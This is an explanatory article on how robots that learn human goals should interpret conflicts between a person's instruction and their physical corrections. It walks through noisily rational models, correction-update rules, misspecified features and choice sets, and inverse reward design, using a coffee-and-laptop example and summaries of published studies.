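# When what a person says contradicts what they physically do to a robot

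## What does it mean for a person's words and touch to conflict?

People who work beside a robot can tell it what they want through several channels. They can give it a spoken or typed instruction, push, pull or steer it while it moves (which roboticists call a physical correction), or demonstrate the whole task themselves. Researchers in reward learning, the branch of robotics and machine learning that infers people's goals from their behaviour, treat input from any of these channels as evidence of what the person wants. Much of their work on words and touch assumes that the two complement each other, but sometimes they conflict, and a person tells the robot to do one thing and pushes it to do another.

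Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot, "Keep the coffee away from my laptop." A minute later, the robot's arm is carrying a full cup the long way around the table when the person pushes the arm, and the cup passes directly over the keyboard.

The setting of the kitchen example comes from laboratory work. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), participants pushed a cup-carrying robot arm away from a laptop in its path. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) trained an arm to hand over a coffee mug under commands such as "Stay away from the laptop". In both experiments the person's input favoured keeping the laptop safe, whereas in the kitchen example the person pushes the arm towards it.

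### Seven explanations for one push

- The words were incomplete. Perhaps the person meant an open laptop and has since closed the lid. Hwang and colleagues study the bare command "Stay away", which leaves out what to stay away from.
- The push was clumsy. The person wanted the cup lower and shoved it sideways in the process. Losey and colleagues simulated someone who wants the cup nearer the table but keeps pulling it towards their own body by accident.
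- The person knows of an obstacle. In a computer-disassembly trial in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot's camera could not see an obstacle, and a human supervisor steered the arm clear with a brief touch.
- They changed their mind. Losey and colleagues note that people's objectives can change from task to task and even from day to day.
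- They said what sounded good. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends.
- They gave in to temptation. Alice may sincerely want to eat better and choose cake in moments of weakness. The coffee drinker may think the short route a bad idea and still want the cup now.
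- Someone else pushed. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024), a review, describes a robot that compares force readings with motor currents to tell accidental collisions from intentional contact. Neither signal identifies whose hand it was.

The right response depends on which of these is true. It involves three separate questions: what the robot should do now, what it should believe the person wants, and what it should do next time.

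| Explanation | Now | Belief about the person's wants | Next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete words | Yield | The laptop matters under a condition they left unsaid | Go round when the condition holds |
| Clumsy push | Lower the cup, then go back to the long route | The laptop matters as much as they said | Go round, with the cup lower |
| Hidden obstacle | Yield at once | Nothing new about the laptop | Go round once the way is clear |
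| Change of mind | Yield | The old instruction has lapsed | Go across |
| Words for show | Yield | The laptop matters less than they said | Probably go across |
| Temptation | Depends on whether judgment or choice should count | Their judgment and their choice differ | Depends on the same point |
| Someone else | Stop, or find out who it is | Nothing new about the first person | Go round |

The hidden obstacle and the change of mind call for the same movement now but opposite behaviour later, so a robot can respond correctly at the time and still learn the wrong lesson. Many robots learn nothing from the push. Bajcsy's lecture slides, *Sources of human feedback*, describe the standard controllers for contact: one resists the push, another lets the person move the arm freely, and a third, impedance control, gives way like a spring. Under all three, the robot resumes its original behaviour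 when the person lets go. That works after a stranger's shove or once the robot has passed an obstacle, but a person who has changed their mind will have to push again on every trip.

### Reward functions, features and weights

To apply what it learns on one trip to the next, the robot needs a description of what the person cares about that is more general than a single path. This is usually a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour by how well it serves what the person wants. The formula takes measurable aspects of the behaviour, called features, and multiplies each by a feature weight, a number for how much the feature matters to the person and whether they want more or less of it. The reward of a route is the sum of these products.

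Suppose the coffee robot scores each route from 0 to 1 on two features. Clearance measures how far the cup stays from the laptop, and directness measures how short the route is. A careful person gives clearance a weight of 1.5 and directness a weight of 1, while a hurried person gives them weights of 0 and 2.

| Route | Clearance | Directness | Reward for the careful person | Reward for the hurried person |
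|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the laptop | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Across the laptop | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Real systems use more features. Hwang and colleagues simulate people who care about five, including the mug's orientation and its distance from a person's face. They give each feature a weight of plus one, minus one or zero, which produces 242 distinct preferences. Weights are useful because they transfer to new situations. For example, Losey and colleagues point out that a robot corrected towards one table will also move closer to a second table.

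The person knows their weights, at least roughly, and the robot does not. It observes only what they choose, and people choose imperfectly. The noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, builds this in by assuming that people usually pick better options and err more often when options are close in value:

P(choice | weights) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

Dividing each value by the sum of the values for all the options gives the probability that the person picks that option. The number β (beta) sets how reliably they pick the better one. If the careful person chooses between the two routes with β = 1, going round scores exp(2), about 7.4, and going across scores exp(1), about 2.7, so they push the cup across the laptop 27% of the time, against their own interest. At β = 3 that falls to 5%. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, their chance of picking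 the worse route approaches zero. If the routes had differed in reward by only 0.1, the person would still pick the worse one about 47.5% of the time at β = 1.

The robot runs this calculation backwards to infer the person's weights from a push. If it starts with even odds on the careful and the hurried weights and then feels a push across the laptop, the probability that the person is careful drops to 27% at β = 1 and to 5% at β = 3. The robot treats the same push as stronger evidence when β is higher.

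In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe that earlier work typically left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed one value for every kind of feedback. They instead estimated β by asking people to give feedback in pursuit of a reward function that the robot already knew. The fitted value led to better learning, even when people's errors were systematic. They also found that overestimating β harms learning more than underestimating it. The coffee example shows why. If a careful person's push was clumsy, the probability that the model gives to that push under their true weights shrinks exponentially as β rises, from 27% at β = 1 to under 1% at β = 5, and the robot becomes sure of the wrong answer. If the person never errs, a low β only leaves the robot less certain than it could be.

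A single β is also too coarse, because people attend to some things and neglect others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives every feature its own β, so that a value of zero means the person chose as if that feature did not exist. If a careful person momentarily forgets the laptop, only directness counts, with a β of 1, and the chance of a push across the keyboard rises from 27% to 62%, even though the person's weights have not changed.

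The robot's list of features may also be at fault. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot estimate β from the push itself. If a person pushes a cup towards the table and the robot has no feature for height above the table, no set of weights explains the push well, so the estimate is low. They treat a low estimate as a warning that the robot may not understand the input, though a clumsy push can also produce one.

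Researchers disagree about whether people really choose this way. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from the idea that people settle for good enough. They assume only that a person falls short of the best reward by some average amount, and the formula gives the distribution that adds no further assumptions. They therefore call it equivalent to bounded rationality, the view that people decide with limited time and attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) rejects this because a person choosing exactly as the formula prescribes would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly and only then err at random. The objection seems right about how people think, but the derivation concerns only the pattern of their choices, for which the formula has worked as an approximation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF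 by Altering Rationality* (2026), on learning from people's comparisons of a model's outputs, still calls the formula the standard model of human decision-making.

### Words and pushes as choices

So far the person has chosen between two routes, but a sentence or a shove is not a route. Jeon and colleagues fit both into the same formula by treating each as a choice from a set of options, often a set that nobody has written down. A rule called the grounding then translates each option into robot behaviour.

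For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown, and each option represents only that path. For a physical correction, the options are all the ways the person could have moved the arm at that moment, and each represents the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position. For an instruction, the options are the things the person might have said, and each represents all the paths consistent with it. Treating speech as a choice also rules out some silly readings. For example, a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still.

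A person's words and touch conflict when they favour different weights. Suppose the coffee drinker could have said either "keep away from the laptop" or "take the shortest way". At β = 1, a careful person says the first 73% of the time and a hurried person says it 27% of the time. A careful person makes the push across the laptop 27% of the time, and a hurried person makes it 73% of the time. Saying "keep away from the laptop" therefore favours the careful person's weights by the same margin as the push favours the hurried person's.

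The definition depends on getting the person's options right, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an unobserved set of options is a risk. In the hidden obstacle example, if something blocks the long way round, the person will cross the laptop whatever their weights, because no other route works. The push then gives no information about their weight on the laptop. A robot that still counts the blocked route as an option will find a conflict where there is none.

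The person also chose to push when they could have spoken. Jeon and colleagues argue that this choice is itself evidence. They tested the idea in a simulated grid with patches of lava, where a simulated person could either redirect the robot or switch it off. When every redirection led through lava and the person switched the robot off, a robot that took the unused option into account became more certain that lava was bad. The same reasoning made the robot's learning worse when the person chose at random between redirecting it and switching it off.

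People may choose speech or touch because it works. In *HINT-Blimp* (2026), participants had to convey one of eight destinations to a robot blimp. With pushes alone, nearly half of the successful trials took a single push. With voice alone, people needed between one and five commands, and 37% of trials failed. Someone who shoves the coffee arm without a word may only be using the quicker method, so a robot should be cautious about inferring much from their silence.

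Other disciplines have their own terms for the gap between saying and doing. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want or would choose, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from the choices people make. They have long argued over which is the better guide to what people want. Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best.

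As Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe Alice's case, a method that learns from her words may confidently conclude that she wants toast, while one that learns from her choices may just as confidently conclude that she wants cake. At least one of these methods is misspecified, meaning that the robot's model of how people speak or act doesn't match how they really do. The noisily rational model, in particular, has no term for akrasia. The akratic coffee drinker pushes the arm deliberately and with full control, against a judgment they still hold. With a low β, the robot will treat the push as a slip of the hand, and with a high β, as strong evidence that the laptop never mattered much to them.

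## What does a push tell a robot about what the person wants?

Under impedance control, the most common way of handling contact, a robot arm moves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path:

restoring force = stiffness × (planned position − actual position) + damping × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

Under impedance control with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a steady push of 20 newtons (roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water) holds the arm 10 centimetres off its path. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes a robot that carries on spilling a drink after someone grabs its arm and lets go. The planned path came from a reward function, and no term in the impedance control equation can change that function. Impedance control therefore suits a robot whose reward function was already right.

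Losey and colleagues assume that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so they treat a push as evidence about the person's feature weights.

### From a push to new weights

Their robot takes four steps when it feels a push.

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the force. The start and end stay where they were, and the bend spreads smoothly to the neighbouring points. The robot takes the bent path as its guess at what the person would have preferred.
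2. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the bent path.
3. It moves its weights by the difference: new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path). The number α (alpha) sets the size of the step.
4. It plans the best path under the new weights and follows that path with impedance control.

Without step 3, the robot uses plain impedance control. The subtraction in that step comes from the noisily rational model. Losey and colleagues assume that a bent path is more probable the more its reward exceeds that of the planned path, and that the true weights probably lie near the robot's initial guess. Under these assumptions, and after some approximation, the subtraction gives the most probable weights.

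In the coffee robot example, pushes can override an earlier instruction. Suppose "Keep the coffee away from my laptop" has led the robot to the careful person's weights, 1.5 for clearance and 1 for directness. A push across the keyboard lowers the route's clearance by 1 and raises its directness by 0.5. With α = 0.5, the weights become 1 and 1.25. Going round still scores higher (1.625 against 1.25), so the robot returns to the long route. A second identical push changes the weights to 0.5 and 1.5, and going across now scores higher (1.5 against 1.25), despite the instruction. With α = 1, a single push would have been enough. The number of pushes needed to overturn an instruction therefore depends on α, and the rule does not depend on where the old weights came from.

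An exact solution would have the robot track the probability of every possible set of weights and plan with all of them in mind. That is far too slow for an arm that someone is holding. Losey and colleagues' robot keeps only the best estimate and plans as if it were about to learn the true weights, so it never acts just to learn more. In a simulation simple enough to compare this method with a fuller calculation, the loss was small. Normalised regret, which measures the reward lost compared with the best behaviour, was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the fuller calculation. But a robot that stores only one estimate has no record of how uncertain that estimate is, so it can't tell a weight based on fifty consistent corrections from one based on a guess.

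Losey and colleagues tested the method on ten people and a JACO2, a robot arm with seven joints. In each task, the arm carried a cup and made one mistake: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table or passed over a laptop. Everyone did each task twice with a learning robot and twice with one under impedance control. With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less of the 15-second run in contact with the arm, and the arm's path was closer to the right one. Differences that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. On a seven-point scale, people rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it did not. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

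This study is good evidence that a robot can learn from sincere corrections. It doesn't show whether a given push is sincere, because the researchers chose the goal, showed everyone the desired path and told them to correct the robot towards it. All ten participants also had technical backgrounds. And the robot had only one weight to learn in each task, so it could not learn about the wrong feature from a push.

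### When a push changes more than the person meant

With several weights to learn, it can. Suppose the robot cares about neither the cup's height nor its tilt, so both weights start at 0. The person pushes the cup down, and their hand twists it slightly. Height changes by −0.3 and tilt by +0.1. With α = 1:

| | Height | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Change along the path | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Weights if the robot updates both | −0.3 | +0.1 |
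| Weights if it updates only the larger change | −0.3 | 0 |

A robot that updates both weights now has a positive weight on tilt. Given two equally low paths, one with the cup level and one with it tilted by 0.5, the robot scores the tilted path 0.05 higher and tips the coffee. Another push of the same kind doubles the error. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and the person has to undo it with more pushes.

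Their remedy is to assume that a person means to change one feature at a time. In the full version of the method, the robot works out how the features of its best path would shift if each weight changed alone, and picks the weight whose shift best matches the push. That takes too long to compute during contact, so the robot instead updates the weight of the feature that changed most. It chooses again at every moment, so the person can fix the height first and the tilt a second later. The simulated person who kept pulling the cup towards their own body had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 moments per run when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one.

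The shortcut fails when the accidental change is bigger than the intended one. If the push lowers the cup by 0.1 and tilts it by 0.3, the robot learns to tilt the cup and learns nothing about height. Updating both weights would at least have moved the height weight in the right direction. The shortcut also depends on how the designer scales the features, since "changed most" means little if one feature runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100. And it assumes that changing one weight mainly changes one feature, which is doubtful for the coffee robot because every gain in clearance makes the route longer.

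A second JACO2 study, with twelve people, compared the two rules. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also carried the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which rule the robot was using.

| | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No clear difference | Better with one-feature updates |
| Final height of the cup | Worse with one-feature updates | Better with one-feature updates |
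| Final angle of the cup | Better with one-feature updates | Better with one-feature updates |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-feature updates | Fewer with one-feature updates |

The poor result for height in the simpler task surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that some downward pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the robot would have passed over height, the feature people were trying to correct. Participants still thought the one-feature robot was better at learning what they meant, and said they had less to undo. The rule made no significant difference to how hard or how long people pushed, and no consistent difference to the path the arm took on that run. The benefit was in the robot's final weights, which govern what it does next time.

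In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose a newer kind of correction that avoids this ambiguity. They point out that when someone drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the drag also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have wanted any of these changes. In their method, the person instead moves the laptop in a virtual copy of the scene until the robot's original motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, the correction can only be about the laptop.

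Ngui and colleagues tested this on a scene with a cup beside a laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of their models could tell which object mattered from corrections to the arm. When the models learned from edits to the scene instead, one came close to marking the right area as off limits, while others marked far too wide an area. The researchers made all the corrections and edits themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop. People can also single out the laptop in words, and a method called QuickLAP uses words alongside physical corrections.

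### Pushes that only make sense together

The update rule interprets each push separately, which goes wrong when a person needs several pushes to make one correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can hold only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct side squeezes the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. A robot that interprets each push separately infers from the first one that the person doesn't mind a squashed bag.

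Li and colleagues score the whole series of pushes. For each candidate set of weights, the robot adds up the reward of every intermediate path, counting recent ones more, and subtracts the effort of all the pushes. It then compares the total with the best total possible with the same number of pushes. Suppose that if the bag's shape matters, the person's two pushes score 1.8 and the best possible pair would score 2. The shortfall of 0.2 gives a likelihood of exp(−0.2), or 0.82. If the shape does not matter, the person's pushes score 2 and the best pair would score 3, because a person indifferent to the bag could have saved the effort of restoring it. The shortfall of 1 gives a likelihood of exp(−1), or 0.37. If the robot started at even odds, it is now 69% confident that the shape matters, even though the first push squeezed the bag.

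Nine people each corrected a pair of real robot arms in this way five times, and the robot had to identify their goal from three candidates.

| What the robot considers | Correct goal identified |
|---|---|
| The whole series of pushes | 82% |
| Only the final path | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

A robot that interpreted the pushes one by one did no better than guessing, which would have scored 33%. A robot that used only the final path did better, but it had to wait until the task was over, and people correcting two arms with one hand could never get the whole path right. In an online version with 15 people and a single simulated robot, using the final path worked about as well as using the whole series of pushes, because people could fix everything.

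When a robot already has an instruction, a push is most likely to mislead it in the first second or two. Suppose someone has said "Keep the coffee away from my laptop", but then drags the coffee towards the laptop to get it past a vase before lifting it clear. Halfway through, the push contradicts the instruction, but by the end it does not. Li and colleagues' method updates its estimate of what the person wants after every push and can revise it after the next one, but it cannot predict whether another push is coming.

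### Pushes that no known feature explains

All these methods assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. If it has a feature for height but not for tilt, and the person twists the cup upright, the twist will usually shift the height a little. The robot then learns something about height that the person didn't mean to teach it.

The estimate of β that Bobu and colleagues treat as a warning depends on how efficient the push was. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows, and compares that with the push it felt:

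β = k ÷ (2λ × (force of the actual push² − force of the gentlest push²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ measures how much they dislike effort. Suppose a force of 6 newtons straight down would have lowered the cup as far as it went. If the person used 6.5 newtons, the difference between the squared forces is 6.25. If they used 10 newtons, mostly sideways, the difference is 64, and β is about ten times smaller. The extra force suggests that they wanted something other than to lower the cup.

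To learn which values of β to trust, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to correct particular features and calculated what the robot would have inferred with and without those features in its model. The robot then multiplies each update by a fraction between 0 and 1. The fraction is higher when the robot's features probably explain the push. If a twist changes the height by −0.1 and the fraction is 0.1, the height weight changes by −0.01 at α = 1.

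Another twelve people tried this on a JACO arm. They corrected the cup's height in two tasks and its angle in two more. In each pair, the robot's model included the feature being corrected in one task but not in the other. When the model included the feature, the new method did as well as ordinary updating. When it did not, the new method led to significantly lower regret, and people reported less unintended learning. They did not report that the robot understood the task any better, and there was no reason to expect it to, because at a fraction of 0 the robot learns no more from a push than it would under impedance control, however good the person's reason for pushing.

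The check can also miss the problem. In a related test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to show a robot how to keep a cup away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for people. Some demonstrations also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, and from at least one of these the robot confidently concluded that the person was trying to avoid the laptop. The reverse could happen in the kitchen. A person may push the coffee across the keyboard very efficiently to keep it off their sleeve, and a robot with no feature for sleeves will take the push as a preference for moving coffee over the laptop.

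One response is to drop the fixed list of features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train a neural network to give what the person did a higher score than slightly altered versions of it. The robot needs no features in advance, and in simulations and a user study it learned more accurately than earlier methods, particularly on unexpected tasks. However, this makes it harder to detect when the robot has misunderstood a push. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more flexible model can nearly always be fitted to a single push, so a wrong explanation will look like a right one with a little noise. Only more pushes, in more varied situations, will reveal the error.

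### Corrections the person could not make

A robot can know every relevant feature and still misread a push if it is wrong about what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper caught their eye, without noticing the cheaper, bigger packet beside it. An observer who assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

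The physical counterpart is limited reach. Suppose the robot is carrying coffee over the middle of the keyboard, where clearance is 0. The person is sitting down and can push the arm only as far as the laptop's edge, where clearance is 0.2. The robot assumes they could have moved it to a clearance of 0.2, 0.6 or 1. Before the push, it considers it equally likely that the person gives clearance a weight of 1.5 or no weight at all. The paths differ only in clearance.

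| Options the robot considers | Belief that the person cares, β = 1 | Belief that the person cares, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it at 0 or nudge it to 0.2 (the truth) | 53% | 59% |
| Move it to 0.2, 0.6 or 1 | 33% | 6% |

The person did all they could to protect the laptop, but the robot inferred that they didn't care about it. A higher β again makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

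Freedman and colleagues measured how such errors affect the reward a robot earns. They simulated people showing a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava, and varied both the routes open to the person and the routes the robot believed were open. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew which routes were open to the person, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

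| Could the person make the best choice? | The robot's list of options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some unreal ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some unreal ones | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

In most trials, the wrong list made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few trials with very large regret, the worst nearly 25. These failures occur when the person's choice is the worst item on the robot's list, as the nudge to 0.2 was, so the robot's estimate moves directly away from the truth. In one trial, a simulated person picked the less bad of two poor routes, and the robot inferred that they wanted to walk through as much lava as possible.

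Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a longer list of options, so that it is less likely to omit the even worse ones the person turned down. This barely helps in the coffee example. Adding "leave it at 0" raises the robot's belief that the person cares from 33% to 37% at β = 1, still well below the initial 50%, because the list still includes corrections beyond the person's reach. The simple update rule does better here because it compares the nudge only with the planned path, which the person certainly could have left alone. Clearance rose by 0.2 relative to that path, so the rule raises the weight.

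The experiments used full demonstrations in simulated grids, so we don't know how often people's reach or strength distorts real corrections. It did happen to the participants who had to move two arms with one pair of hands. Comparing their push with the planned path did not protect against the distortion, because the only push they could make did some harm as well as good.

### What the moment of a push adds

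The person also decides when to push, which most methods ignored until recently. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when people would step in, using measures such as how directly the arm was heading for the goal and how easily someone could tell the goal from its motion. They then used the model in reverse to find which goal would make an intervention at the observed moment most likely. Timing helped the robot guess the goal as soon as the correction began, from where the person took hold and which way they first moved, but it added little to a precise estimate based on where they let go.

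Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also use the robot's behaviour before the push as evidence. Their data are 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. From each correction they infer that the person preferred the corrected motion to the one it replaced, and that each position just before the push was worse than the last. Neither inference requires the correction to be ideal, only an acceptable way out of a bad position. That is a safer assumption when people cannot always make the correction they want.

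Comparisons from after the push revealed the person's goal well, and those from before it best predicted when someone would intervene, with an average error of about a second. A model that combined them did well at both, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the model to control a robot, so they have not tested whether it would reduce how often people need to push it.

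The timing of a push could help separate some of the explanations for it. Someone who pushes as soon as the coffee robot's arm starts along the long route probably objects to the route, while someone who waits until the cup is beside their elbow may object only to that part of it. But timing also depends on what people think of the robot. Wang and colleagues report from earlier work that people step in sooner when a robot seems competent, and sometimes correct it when nothing is wrong.

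## How can an instruction fail to say what the person wants?

A robot can misread words as easily as pushes. Suppose the coffee drinker said "Keep the coffee away from my laptop" while typing. An hour later, the laptop is shut in a bag on the same table, and the robot is bringing another cup. If the robot follows the instruction literally, it takes the long way round the bag. If it instead treats the instruction as evidence of what the speaker wants, it has to consider why someone in that situation would have said it. The speaker could just as well have wanted to keep coffee out of the open keyboard as to keep it away from the laptop at all times.

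### Reading an instruction as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gave a formula for the evidential reading. It deals with engineers who leave something out when they write reward functions for AI agents. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through it. The paper's robot instead treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants. On ground without lava, a function that penalises lava produces the same driving as one that doesn't, so Alice's choice of function is no evidence about whether she minds lava.

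Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that people tend to state objectives that work well, by their own standards, in the situations they have in mind:

P(s | w, M) ∝ exp(β × R(s, w, M))

Here s is what the person said, w is their true feature weights and M is the situation they had in mind. R is the reward, judged by w, of what the robot would do in M if it followed s. As before, β sets how reliably people choose well. To get from the statement back to the weights, the robot multiplies this probability by how likely it thought those weights were beforehand:

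P(w | s, M) ∝ P(s | w, M) × P(w)

This is the same noisily rational model, except that the robot judges the person's choice of words by the situation the person had in mind, which may differ from the robot's current situation.

In the coffee example, suppose the person again had a choice between "keep away from my laptop" and "take the shortest way". The robot starts by considering three kinds of person equally likely. Two have the careful person's weights, but one of them cares about clearance only while the laptop is open. The third has the hurried person's weights. With β = 1 and an open laptop in mind:

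| What the person cares about | Chance they say "keep away" | Belief after hearing it | Better route past the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop, open or shut | 73% | 42% | Round |
| The laptop only while open | 73% | 42% | Across |
| Speed | 27% | 16% | Across |

The instruction makes it less likely that the person is the hurried one, but it doesn't help the robot tell the two careful ones apart, because both would have said the same thing about an open laptop. Under these beliefs, the average reward is 1.21 for going round the bag and 1.16 for going across it, so the robot is almost indifferent between them. One push across the bag would raise its belief that the person cares only about an open laptop to 54%. The person could then have meant both the instruction and the push.

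The result depends on M. If the person had said the same words with the laptop already in the bag, the robot's belief that they care about it whether it is open or shut would be 53% instead of 42%. They might care about a shut laptop because the bag leaks, for example. A robot that wrongly assumes they were thinking of an open laptop will discount an instruction they meant literally. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, explains that the method also takes as known all the objectives the person could have stated and how the robot would behave under each. An engineer may be able to get this information from a test environment, but a robot in a kitchen has to guess most of it.

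People make similar guesses all the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to pragmatics, the study of how listeners interpret a phrase by considering what the speaker could have said instead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass and targets, with lava added only after the designer had fixed the reward function. Their robot generated a range of reward functions consistent with the stated one and chose the route with the best worst-case result across them. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed the stated function literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets processed the readings first, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

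A robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. The worst case also depends on where each reward function puts its zero. In the coffee example, the lowest possible reward is 0.5 for going round and 1 for going across, so the robot would cross the bag. Yet crossing loses 1 unit of reward if the person wants the bag protected, while the detour loses 0.5 if the person cares only about open laptops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured rewards against a common reference point, and the one that worked best was what the robot would have done in the original situation.

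No people took part in these experiments, and the model treats a designer's errors as random. Real speakers' mistakes are more systematic, and the speakers often notice them.

### Slips of the tongue

Someone who says "reach the red cube" may have meant the green one. *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (Röder and Eppe, 2022) distinguishes this kind of slip from an ambiguous instruction, such as "grasp the cube" when there are two, and from a failure of shared understanding, as when a robot mistakes a red apple for a tomato. A robot can detect the ambiguity by counting the cubes, but nothing similar reveals the slip, because the instruction is clear and the red cube is within reach. The robot usually has to wait for the speaker to notice.

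In *Do this instead*, Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022) built robots that respond when speakers correct themselves. The robot listens for 11 phrases that often introduce a correction, including "actually", "sorry" and "I mean". It then checks that the new sentence shares some structure with the last one, so that "Wait for me to give you the block" does not count as a correction. If the new sentence passes this check, the robot cancels its current goal and fills any gaps in the new instruction from the original one. For example, if someone says "Retrieve the block from the Alpha desk" and then "Actually, use the Beta desk", the robot changes the location but still retrieves the block.

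Sometimes the robot has already acted on the mistake. In one demonstration, an arm had put a soda on a plate when the operator switched to a different meal. The software compared the state of the plate with what the new meal required, found that the soda conflicted, and had the arm remove it before starting again. Thierauf and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can't undo some actions, such as breaking an object or spilling coffee into a keyboard.

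Thierauf and colleagues asked 30 people to read instructions and click on a picture to show what they would do, to see whether people interpret corrections the same way as the software. Of 1,080 responses, 997 matched the software's. Agreement fell to 79% for relative movements, such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead", where the software assumed that the listener should undo the first move. The survey covered only explicit corrections, and the researchers note that speakers don't always signal that they are correcting themselves. If the speaker left out a word like "actually", the robot would treat the correction as its next task.

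A speaker can say "actually" to signal a correction, but a push has no such signal. When the coffee drinker pushes the cup across the laptop, they may be taking back the instruction, making an exception to it or correcting a slip they have just noticed.

Corrections can be wrong. In *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2021) simulated a teacher who watches an agent build towers of coloured blocks and corrects it with sentences like "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks". The agent starts out knowing neither the rules nor what "red" means. The teacher sometimes misses a mistake, and sometimes objects just after a good move, perhaps because the teacher has only just noticed an earlier mistake.

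The mistake-aware agent distinguishes between what the teacher said and whether its latest move was wrong. Suppose the teacher misses 10% of mistakes and objects to 5% of good moves, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its latest move was wrong. If the teacher objects, the agent raises that estimate to 82%. If the teacher stays silent, the agent lowers it to about 3%. An agent that trusted the teacher completely would raise it to 100% or lower it to 0%.

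Appelgren and Lascarides compared the two agents on 50 building problems. Some moves broke no rule immediately but made the tower impossible to finish. When the teacher missed only these moves, the agents did equally well, because every objection they heard was justified. When the teacher also missed obvious mistakes and objected to good moves, the trusting agent did much worse and sometimes failed to learn the task. The mistake-aware agent did far better, but the researchers had given it the teacher's true error rate, whereas a household robot would have to estimate how often its owner misspeaks.

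### Do people know what they want?

Someone who misspeaks still knows what they meant, but some psychologists have raised the more basic question of whether people can accurately report what goes on in their own minds.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with whatever cause seems plausible, much as an outsider would.

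They acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, position may have been only one cause among several, and some participants may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study tested the wrong thing, because knowing what caused a decision is different from being aware of making it.

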